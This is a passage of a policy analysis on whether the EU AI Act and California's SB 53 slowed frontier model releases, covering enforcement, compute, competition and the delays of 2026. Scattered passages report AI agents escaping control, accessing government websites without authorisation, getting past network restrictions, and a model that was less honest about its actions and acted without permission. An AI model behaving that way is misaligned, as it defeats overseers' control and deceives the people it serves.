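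The 0.033% figure is weak evidence about frontier developers. Most of the repositories are small projects or datasets to which the duties for general-purpose models don't apply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google distribute their main models elsewhere. A developer can also meet every requirement without mentioning the Act on the repository page. The study is useful here because it covers the people with the least legal support, for whom new paperwork might have been the greatest burden. Very few of them had written anything about the Act a year after the duties began. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues could not tell whether these people were unaware of the Act, lacked templates or believed the open-source exemption covered them.

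The heaviest EU duty is the risk assessment behind the Model Report. Companies send the full report to the AI Office, so outsiders can't check whether a company completed it on time or how long it took. The training-data summary is easier to audit, but it was not the duty most likely to delay a launch.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission took its first formal steps, a set of requests for information, in the last full week of August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One group of requests asked about safety, security and outside evaluation, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed training-data summary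 and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. This suggests that non-compliance was more widespread than the 20 missing summaries in the audit indicated.

In October the Commission confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI over incidents in which their agents had escaped control, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If that interpretation is correct, developers may need to secure their tests more carefully, which could delay a model well before they start any launch paperwork.

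All of these steps are requests for information, and none of the reports describes a fine or an order to hold back a model. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so a developer could reasonably have expected few inspections.

California has gone to court, but apparently not over SB 53. When Fortune asked about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September the office announced an investigation into the Hugging Face incident and then served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

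Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices in general, so a breach of another statute can support a claim under it, but the press coverage does not mention SB 53. The state seeks $2,500 per violation and a court order to change how OpenAI works. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, as quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

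The suit concerns how OpenAI tested its models. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta accuses the company of putting "growth and rapid model development" ahead of safety. The allegation, which is untested, is that OpenAI moved too fast, so it doesn't suggest that regulation slowed the company. If the court orders changes, they could delay later models, but the delay would come from the court order rather than a duty to disclose.

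Much about SB 53 also remains unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California as just beginning to implement the law in November 2026. The report's open questions include which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how the state should sort incident reports. The report predicts that the law will produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. If California later demands more detailed frameworks, developers will have more promises to keep, and the law could begin to delay releases, which it did not do in its first year.

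### What weak compliance does to a null result

Release counts can help show whether the laws slowed releases, given how developers actually followed them and authorities actually enforced them. The counts provide very little evidence about whether the same laws would slow a developer that complied fully. A drug trial has the same limitation if half the patients don't take their pills. Finding no difference between the groups would be evidence about the effect of prescribing the drug, but would reveal very little about the effect of taking it.

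Weak compliance also makes a slowdown harder to detect. If full compliance cut a developer's releases by 20%, but only a third of releases complied fully, the total would fall by less than 7%, or about 3 releases out of 45.

A fall in releases around August 2025 would have to be about 60% or larger to show up reliably in the counts. If a law affects only the share c of releases whose developers comply, those releases would have to fall by 60% ÷ c to reach that threshold. That is a fall of 75% at a compliance rate of 80%, and 100% at a rate of 60%. At lower rates, the test might not detect an effect even if every compliant developer stopped releasing models.

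Dividing the observed change by the compliance rate does not correct for incomplete compliance. Developers choose which duties to neglect, and they have the most reason to neglect those that would take the most time, so the work they do complete is the part least likely to delay a launch.

The null result is somewhat more informative for SB 53's transparency report, because major developers were already publishing system cards and continued to do so. It suggests that this duty places little burden on such companies. It can't show how much the duty would burden a developer that had never written a system card, or what would happen if a framework forced a company to hold back a model it was determined to release.

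## What else changed the pace of releases over the same months?

The five large American developers made 31 releases in the year before the EU duties began and 36 in the year after. Over the same months they gained far more computing power, changed how they train models, relied more on AI in their own research and faced more competing launches. Most of these changes probably sped up releases, which would hide any slowdown caused by the laws. Shortages of computing power tended to slow releases, as did safety pauses and government orders in 2026.

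### Computing power

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spend the most on data centres. Their combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) was $410 billion in 2025. After the first quarter of 2026, they planned to spend $725 billion that year (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*, 2026). By the end of October, they planned to spend $720 to $740 billion (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Fitzgerald's figures imply that they spent about $250 billion in 2024, so the plans for 2026 were nearly three times that amount.

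Spending is a loose measure of computing power. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's 2026 budget to higher memory prices, which add no computing power. Microsoft later cut its spending plan from about $190 billion to $175 billion because of an accounting change that moved some data-centre leases out of the total, according to *Over $700 Billion for 2026* (2026). Computing power also grew faster than spending. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

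The size of individual sites better indicates how much computing power a developer can use for training. Epoch AI measures sites in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The largest site had 80,000 in August 2024, 300,000 in June 2025 and 760,000 in May 2026.

New chips take a long time to affect a release date. Buying tens of thousands of them takes about half a year, and building a data centre usually takes one to two years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The developer then has to train the model, and Epoch AI notes that the public announcement often comes weeks or months after training ends. The fastest known case, xAI's Grok 3, still took about nine months. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, had about 100,000 chips running by early September 2024, and launched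 Grok 3 in February 2025 after training it there.

Developers must therefore have ordered many of the chips used for the late-2025 releases before the EU duties began. The four companies spent $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, too late to affect any of the 36 releases.

This growth makes a before-and-after count more likely to miss a slowdown. It was also steady. Epoch AI fitted a single growth rate of 72% a year to spending by the same four companies plus Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. A trend line drawn from earlier years, like the one for capability scores, already includes the effect of steady growth, but a comparison of one year's count with the next does not.

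### More chips did not always mean more releases

If computing power drove release counts directly, the developers that gained the most computing power would have increased their pace of releases the most. The table below compares each developer's largest site in Epoch AI's data with the developer's release events in the years before and after 2 August 2025. We matched sites to developers by the users and owners that Epoch AI lists.

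| Developer | Largest tracked site, 2 August 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Largest tracked site, 1 June 2026 | Releases, year before | Releases, year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 150,000 | 510,000 | 9 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 300,000 | 690,000 | 3 | 11 |
| Google | 110,000 | 310,000 | 11 | 8 |
| Meta | None | 760,000 | 4 | 2 |
| xAI | 280,000 | 560,000 | 4 | 4 |

Anthropic best fits the idea that more computing power led to more releases. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, went from no working chips in May 2025 to the equivalent of 300,000 H100s on 23 June, less than six weeks before the EU duties began. Anthropic's releases then rose from 3 to 11. Because the new chips and the EU duties came so close together, the timing can't show how many releases Anthropic would have made without the law.

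The other rows don't fit this pattern well. xAI's largest site doubled in size while its number of releases stayed at four, and Meta opened the largest site in the table but released fewer models. The table is only a rough guide, because it leaves out smaller sites. The tracker also covers few sites older than 2024, so "None" for Meta means that it had no large new site, not that it had no chips.

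A developer can also use extra chips to train one larger model, run more experiments or serve more customers instead of releasing more often. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI, for example, pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

### Why training compute can't simply be controlled for

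To control for computing power as a confounder, researchers would need to compare releases made with similar amounts of it, but developers don't publish those amounts for their leading closed models of 2026. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual score of what developers disclose, lists training compute among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

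Outside estimates can't show how much computing went into a single model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of the total computing capacity of five leading developers. Estimating one model's computing from a developer's total requires knowing what share of research computing goes into the final training run. Epoch AI had only three data points on that share, two of them from the stock-market filings of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

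It is also unclear which measure of computing resources to control for. OpenAI very likely used less computing power for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI's resources would seem to have shrunk by the first measure and almost doubled by the second. Synthetic data complicates the measurement further, because when a large model writes training text for a small one, some of the large model's computing should arguably count toward the small one.

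Even with perfect figures for training compute, controlling for compute could remove part of the laws' effect from the estimate. Both laws use thresholds of training compute, so a developer might train a smaller model to stay below one, and the smaller training run would then be an effect of the law.

### Upgrades without a new base model

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, which can take months, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model for particular uses. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

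Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computing for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models changed this by making extra post-training far more productive. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI puts the cost of a model like GPT-4.5 at $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. With the newer methods, the same $2 million of post-training could reach similar performance with only $20 million of pretraining.

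The change affects release dates because a developer can improve a model without starting again. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on its general model V3 and released it 25 days after V3. OpenAI and Anthropic generally don't say which of their releases share a base model, but their version numbers are consistent with repeated upgrades. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI released seven numbered versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 between 7 August 2025 and 9 July 2026, an average of 56 days apart. Anthropic released seven versions of Claude Opus, from Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 5 in July 2026, an average of 71 days apart.

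GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 and Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.8 account for 11 of the 36 release events in the year after the EU duties began. The new method didn't necessarily add all 11, because the year before also had upgrades, including Google's many snapshots of Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI released its first reasoning models only six weeks into that year. Developers' greater use of the method in the second year biases the comparison and would hide a slowdown.

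The effect may not last. Developers were able to increase reinforcement learning very quickly because they had used so little of it before. Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more computing power when it answers. He expects further increases on that scale to become impractical soon. In September 2025, Epoch AI judged that the growth in post-training could not continue for much more than a year, and expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs for GPT-6.

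Larger training runs take longer, so releases could become less frequent from late 2026, just after the Commission gained the power to fine developers. Comparing the number of releases before and after August 2026 could then show a slowdown that the fines didn't cause. But earlier attempts at larger pretraining didn't always produce lasting products. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining as GPT-4, and OpenAI quietly retired it, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

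### AI that helps to build AI

In June 2026 the researcher Ethan Mollick suggested that if AI could improve itself even slightly, the developers with the best tools should release products faster and faster. He thought this was already happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but nowhere else. SwiftAlerts counted releases to test the idea and found that since 2023 Anthropic had roughly tripled its yearly rate and OpenAI had more than doubled its.

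SwiftAlerts attributes the change in pace to engineers using the current model to write the software for training and testing the next one. Anthropic's engineers do this with a programming tool called Claude Code, and OpenAI's use one called Codex. Each model shortens the work on its successor, although a released model doesn't learn anything on its own.

How much this can speed up releases depends on how much of the schedule is programming. Suppose a developer needs 60 days per release and spends 24 of them programming. If AI makes programming five times as fast, those 24 days shrink to about 5, and the whole cycle takes 41 days, which allows about nine releases a year instead of six. Even instant programming would leave 36 days of training, testing and review. Further improvements to programming tools would therefore bring smaller and smaller gains unless AI also shortened those steps.

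There is good evidence that developers use these tools more, but much less evidence that the tools keep shortening the release cycle. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision) has recently doubled about every month. That figure measures the value of the usage at OpenAI's public prices, not the time saved, and researchers may be using agents for extra experiments that don't bring a launch closer.

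OpenAI's releases don't show a similar acceleration. It had only slightly more releases from August to mid-November in 2026 than in the same period of 2025. The intervals within the GPT-5 line also grew in 2026, from 28 days before GPT-5.4 to 49 before GPT-5.5 and 77 before GPT-5.6. A loop that kept speeding itself up should have shortened these intervals, though a few long ones don't prove that the tools have no effect. The best capability scores also rose in a straight line, without the upward curve that such a loop would produce.

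Google's releases also count against the theory. Its Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch AI's index in November 2025, so Google had a capable model to work with, yet SwiftAlerts found no acceleration in the company's releases apart from a burst in spring 2026. SwiftAlerts also acknowledges that more money, better management or a decision to launch more often would produce the same pattern as AI-assisted research.

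If AI tools did shorten the release cycle, they would hide any slowdown caused by the laws, mainly at Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies made 22 of the 36 releases in the year after the EU duties began.

### Competition and money

A rival's launch gives a developer a reason to release sooner and accept a smaller improvement. GPT-5 may be an example. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI chose a smaller model partly because training a larger one would have taken too long while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. OpenAI launched GPT-5 five days after the EU duties began, so competition may have added a release to the "after" year.

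As a rough measure of outside pressure, we counted release events from developers other than the five, including only those where the model scored within ten points of the best score at the time. Epoch AI's table has 11 in the year before the EU duties and 15 in the year after. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot had such releases in both years, Microsoft and the French company Mistral only in the first, and Z.ai and MiniMax only in the second. Thinking Machines, which released its first models in July 2026, falls just outside the ten-point limit.

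The count covers only the five American developers, so these newcomers can affect it only by changing what the five do. More competing launches would tend to hide a slowdown by pushing the five to release faster. But this pressure may not have grown as much as the number of launches suggests. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models with public weights, which include most Chinese models, trailed the best closed models by four months in the first part of 2026, slightly more than in October 2025.

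Revenue affects release dates mainly by paying for staff and computing power. The link is fairly direct for OpenAI, which reportedly rents most of its chips through long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Demand for rented computing was growing quickly. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that sales at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose 48% from a year earlier to $33.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

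Investors were less certain that the spending would pay off. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost $500 billion in market value in one day in late October, after reporting slower growth in advertising. If investors became less willing to pay for new data centres, releases might slow, but probably not before 2027 because of the long lead times.

### Meta's missing year

Epoch AI's table lists no Meta releases for the 367 days between Llama 4 Maverick on 6 April 2025 and Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, so the gap might look like an effect of the law.

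However, the gap had already lasted 118 days when the EU duties began, and Meta had problems with its models before then. Epoch AI notes that Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but didn't clearly beat rivals' best models. A developer in that position might well spend a year on a new model line whatever the law required.

Meta released Muse Spark a few months after its Prometheus data centre grew from 92,000 H100 equivalents in October 2025 to 410,000 in January 2026. The timing suggests Meta was waiting for computing power, but Epoch AI's data don't show where Meta trained the model.

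About two thirds of the gap falls in the "after" year, so if the laws didn't cause Meta's delay, the gap makes them look more harmful than they were. If Meta had matched its earlier count of four releases, the total after August 2025 would have been 38, and the rate ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 1.16. Still, it would be a mistake to exclude Meta for having few releases without also excluding Anthropic, which had unusually many.

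### Shortages

Despite record spending, developers couldn't get all the computing power they wanted. Epoch AI found in mid-2026 that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Developers need the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to train models, so a popular product can leave less capacity for training the next model. A developer may also postpone a launch until it can handle the expected traffic. In October 2026, Meta told investors that its new Muse app was proving extremely computing-intensive, according to The Business Times.

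Some of the planned capacity also arrived late. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because of delays in what it called "third party capacity deliveries", according to Fitzgerald. The delays may get longer as sites grow. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and releasing a model. At the sites covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it takes 1 to 3.6 years to get from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power.

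Any launch delayed by a chip shortage in 2026 falls after both laws took effect, so shortages would exaggerate the slowdown attributed to the laws. None of these sources reports how many releases developers postponed for lack of chips, so the bias could range from negligible to large enough to cancel much of the speed-up from other causes.

### How the assumed background trend fixes the answer

Suppose that, without the law, all these other causes together would have changed the number of releases by a proportion g. The law's implied effect is then

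(36 ÷ 31) ÷ (1 + g) − 1.

The next table applies this to the comparison around the EU date, treating any change that other causes don't explain as the effect of the law.

| Assumed change from other causes | Expected releases without the law | Actual releases | Implied effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 27.9 | 36 | +29% |
| 0% | 31 | 36 | +16% |
| +10% | 34.1 | 36 | +6% |
| +25% | 38.8 | 36 | −7% |
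| +50% | 46.5 | 36 | −23% |
| +100% | 62 | 36 | −42% |

If other causes would have raised releases by 50%, the EU law prevented about ten releases, a fall of 23%. If they would have raised releases by only 10%, the same counts give about two more releases than expected. Under California's law, releases rose from 24 to 26, but if other causes would have raised them by 10%, that is a fall of 2% from the expected number.

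Modest guesses about each cause can produce either answer. If computing power raised releases by 20%, the change in training method by 15% and AI-assisted research by 10%, the combined increase would be 1.20 × 1.15 × 1.10 − 1, or about 52%. If the effects were 5%, 3% and 2%, the increase would be about 10%. Multiplying the effects also assumes that the causes act independently, which they don't. For example, AI-assisted research needs chips, and revenue from AI products pays for those chips.

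Chance widens the range further, because the 95% interval for the EU rate ratio runs from 0.72 to 1.88. Even if an analyst knew that the other causes would have raised releases by exactly 50%, the law's implied effect could be anything from a 52% fall to a 25% rise.

Releases rose from 17 to 31 before the EU duties, but nothing guaranteed another rise like that, so the earlier growth doesn't settle which assumption is right. Nobody has measured how many releases the other causes would have produced on their own, and we would need that number to tell from these counts whether the law slowed releases.

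## What caused the delays that did occur?

Researchers can look at each model that was released late or never released and ask why, instead of counting releases. That way, they don't have to guess how many releases there would have been without the laws. But this method depends on having a trustworthy reason for each delay, and it misses any delay that never became public.

### GovAI's study of 375 releases

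*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all. They then used public sources to judge the most likely primary cause of each delay or non-release, though there may have been other causes.

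Developers delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. That is about 41 and 26 cases, which together nearly match GovAI's total of 68, so GovAI apparently counts a model twice if it was late in both markets. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases (82%) mainly to regulation. It attributes nine to other causes, such as too little computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready, which leaves three cases in neither group.

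Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face more difficulty than text models. The UK has broadly similar data protection law but had fewer delays. According to GovAI, this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applies to language models.

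Meta had the highest rate, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and 15% in the UK. In July 2024 it said it would keep a multimodal Llama model out of the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to an AFP report published on SpaceWar. Meta explained that the difficulty was complying with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The EU published the AI Act that same month, so a researcher who had only Meta's first statement could easily have blamed that law instead.

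The delays rarely affected the best model at the time. Europeans waited 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app while the model ranked first on the ECI, though EU developers got API access as soon as Americans did. The top-ranked model was never delayed in the UK.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any release. Co-author John Lidiard blamed the delays on European regulation, "primarily the GDPR" (quoted in Markeviciute, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). The researchers also cautioned that enforcing the AI Act could create barriers later (reported by Figueiredo, MLex, 2026).

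This is the most direct evidence available on whether the EU duties delayed releases in Europe, but it covers only ten months under those duties and no period when the Commission could enforce them. At the dataset's average pace of about four releases a month, ten months would contain 39 releases. If the Act had delayed one release in twenty, there would still be about a one in seven chance of finding no such delays. Developers now release models faster than that average, so finding none is somewhat more informative than this estimate suggests.

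The report has not been formally peer reviewed, and its coding depends on what companies chose to say in public. Its use of American release dates as the baseline is a bigger problem for judging whether regulation slowed releases, because the comparison can detect only delays confined to Europe. If the EU's risk assessment led OpenAI to postpone a launch by three weeks everywhere, the European and American dates would move together and GovAI would record no delay. The same applies to a worldwide delay caused by California's SB 53. A model that a developer abandoned would have no American release date to compare with.

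GovAI found no delays in either market for models publicly released in the first five months of 2026. It also found several models that developers offered only to selected organisations, and it suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation.

### Models held back in 2026

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of what it called "unprecedented cybersecurity risks", according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS. It shared the model with a group of large organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient, but less than three months later it released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model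 for general use* (2026). Fable 5 came out on 9 June with safeguards against misuse for hacking or biology. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

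The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the order was justified. The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting past the model's safeguards. It argued that weaker models already on sale could do the same things, and that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new frontier releases. It still trained an additional safeguard, which blocks more harmless requests as a side effect.

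On 26 June, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. The order worked as a gating rule for those 19 days and was unrelated to either transparency law.

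The federal government intervened more mildly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. At its request, OpenAI limited the model to vetted partners and delayed the full public launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 26 June that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal", and the model's date in Epoch AI's table is 9 July. If OpenAI would otherwise have opened the model to everyone by the day of Altman's post, the request may account for 13 of the 77 days between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, an unusually long gap.

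Federal review may have become a regular step in releasing frontier models. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports, citing Politico's sources, that in September the White House asked both companies not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. The companies launched those models on 22 September, and nothing in the article suggests that the request delayed the public release. Any delay from such reviews would come after both transparency laws took effect, so a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute it to the laws.

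OpenAI's delays followed a series of incidents in which its agents exceeded their instructions. In August, it paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news site unwire.hk on the company's 18 November account.

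On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). According to Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI released the next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to customers on 17 November, between 17 and 47 days after the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra.

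Meta has said less about its delay. In September, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

Anthropic announced the most recent delays on 30 November, in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. It had also limited its employees' use of one model and postponed the early training of its next model from November to January. Amodei called the training delay a proactive step, not a response to a particular risk, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

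### How these cases appear in release data

The Fable order is a useful test of whether release counts show interruptions, because its cause, dates and effect on customers are all on record. Epoch AI's table misses the interruption because it gives Fable 5 a release date of 9 June and has no field showing that the model went offline three days later. The other cases also left little trace in the data.

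| Case in 2026 | What happened | Trace in release dates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations only, from April | No row in Epoch's table |
| Claude Fable 5 | Offline from 12 June to 1 July | Still dated 9 June |
| GPT-5.6 | Vetted partners first, public launch later | Dated 9 July, with no sign of a delay |
| OpenAI's training pause | 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI launched models on 22 and 29 September |
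| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, never released | No release to date |

The distortion is large for Anthropic. Epoch's table gives the company two release events in June 2026, matching its highest monthly count in the year after the EU duties began. Yet customers couldn't use the better of its new models for most of that month. But removing Fable 5 would lower the five developers' total for the year from 36 to 35 and the rate ratio from 1.16 to 1.13, a change much too small to notice.

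The capability trend doesn't show the withdrawal either. No customer had access to Fable 5 for 19 days, more than a fifth of the time it held the ECI record up to the end of August. During those days, the best available model in the table scored 0.8 points lower. Epoch's chart shows a new high, without the dip that would appear in a chart of the best model on sale.

Release dates can show delays before a launch, but not withdrawals after one. The request about GPT-5.6 probably delayed its release, but a two-week delay is too small to stand out among OpenAI's usual gaps between releases. If the Commission used its new power to have a model withdrawn, the release counts would not change, so collecting more of them would not reveal the withdrawal.

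*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the release of models with public weights, proposes recording four milestones for each model: its announcement, its availability as a hosted service, the publication of its weights and its deployment by particular groups of users. A single date would not be enough for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which customers could use online on 16 July, eleven days before Moonshot published the weights. The four milestones would also distinguish Mythos Preview's restricted release from a public one. To cover the Fable order, the record would also need the dates on which access stopped and resumed.

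### How far to trust the stated reasons

A company has some freedom in how it explains a delay. Blaming regulation can help it argue for weaker rules, and citing safety can make it look responsible when the product wasn't ready. A developer short of computing power also has a commercial reason to restrict a large model to a few customers, even if it attributes the restriction to safeguards. The reasons given in 2026 may still be true, but some have better support than others.

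The Fable order is the best-supported cause. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic publicly opposed the order and had no reason to invent it. The government's motive is less certain. According to Politico reporting cited in Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and the company had resisted. The two sides had also clashed earlier in the year over military uses of Anthropic's models. The motive affects whether the order was wise, but the government caused the withdrawal in either case.

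OpenAI's explanation for scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra is fairly convincing because it is specific and unflattering. OpenAI said the new model deceived users more than the old one did, which a company looking for an excuse would be unlikely to say. The decision also meant giving up an October launch of its most capable product. That was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because OpenAI already expected its next models to be more capable and had one on sale seven weeks after the announcement.

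Anthropic's November delays are harder to judge. Amodei called them "costly" in an essay published 11 days after the company's stock market debut, when investors had reason to want new products. However, in the same essay he argued for legislation to slow AI development, and he hopes Anthropic's example will push rivals to adopt similar practices, so the delays support his political case. His stated reason for them may also be sincere, but outsiders can't check what standard the misuse classifiers failed to meet.

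Even the basic facts can differ between a company's statement and the news. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports a six-week delay in releasing a model. Scripps News, which carried CNN's report, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, which draws on the Associated Press, instead report a six-week delay in training the next model. Scripps News also reports a release pause with no stated end. A researcher coding this case could therefore record a different delay depending on which reports they used.

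Reports of OpenAI's September pause also differ about what triggered it. Beaumont places the pause after the company disclosed that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. According to unwire.hk, OpenAI later linked it to an internal research model that got past network restrictions. Both accounts involve a loss of control over agents, so the broad cause is fairly certain, though the specific trigger is not.

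In November, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to unwire.hk's summary, many employees doubted that their companies could release these models safely, and some feared that management would put commercial interests first. Both companies were reportedly discussing whether to keep their most capable models for internal use or make them available only for particular purposes. OpenAI told Axios that its stricter safety requirements might slow its releases.

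Unannounced delays are a more serious gap in the evidence than dubious explanations. Developers seldom publish launch dates in advance, so they can usually postpone a model without telling anyone. The GPT-6.1 Astra case became public when The Wall Street Journal reported it. A disclosure duty is most likely to cause delays like a two-week wait for a lawyer to approve a system card, which a newspaper would probably never report. No developer named either transparency law as the reason in any of the known 2026 cases, but those cases are a poor sample for estimating how often the laws delayed a release.

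### Was a voluntary pause really voluntary?

SB 53 makes a large developer's own framework binding, so a decision to hold back a model is harder to interpret. When OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't meet "the bar", it could have meant a standard in its framework or a stricter internal standard that it was free to waive.

Suppose a company's framework prohibits a release until certain safeguards work, and the company waits two months for them. SB 53 caused none of that delay if the company would have waited anyway, but it caused six or seven weeks of it if the company would otherwise have given in to commercial pressure after two weeks. Outsiders can't tell which case occurred, because they see a two-month delay and a statement about safety in both.

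Companies have little reason to say whether the law caused a delay. A developer that says the law stopped a release also admits that it wanted to release a model its own framework didn't allow. Calling the delay voluntary sounds better and leaves the company freer to decide differently next time, because it hasn't conceded that its framework required the delay.

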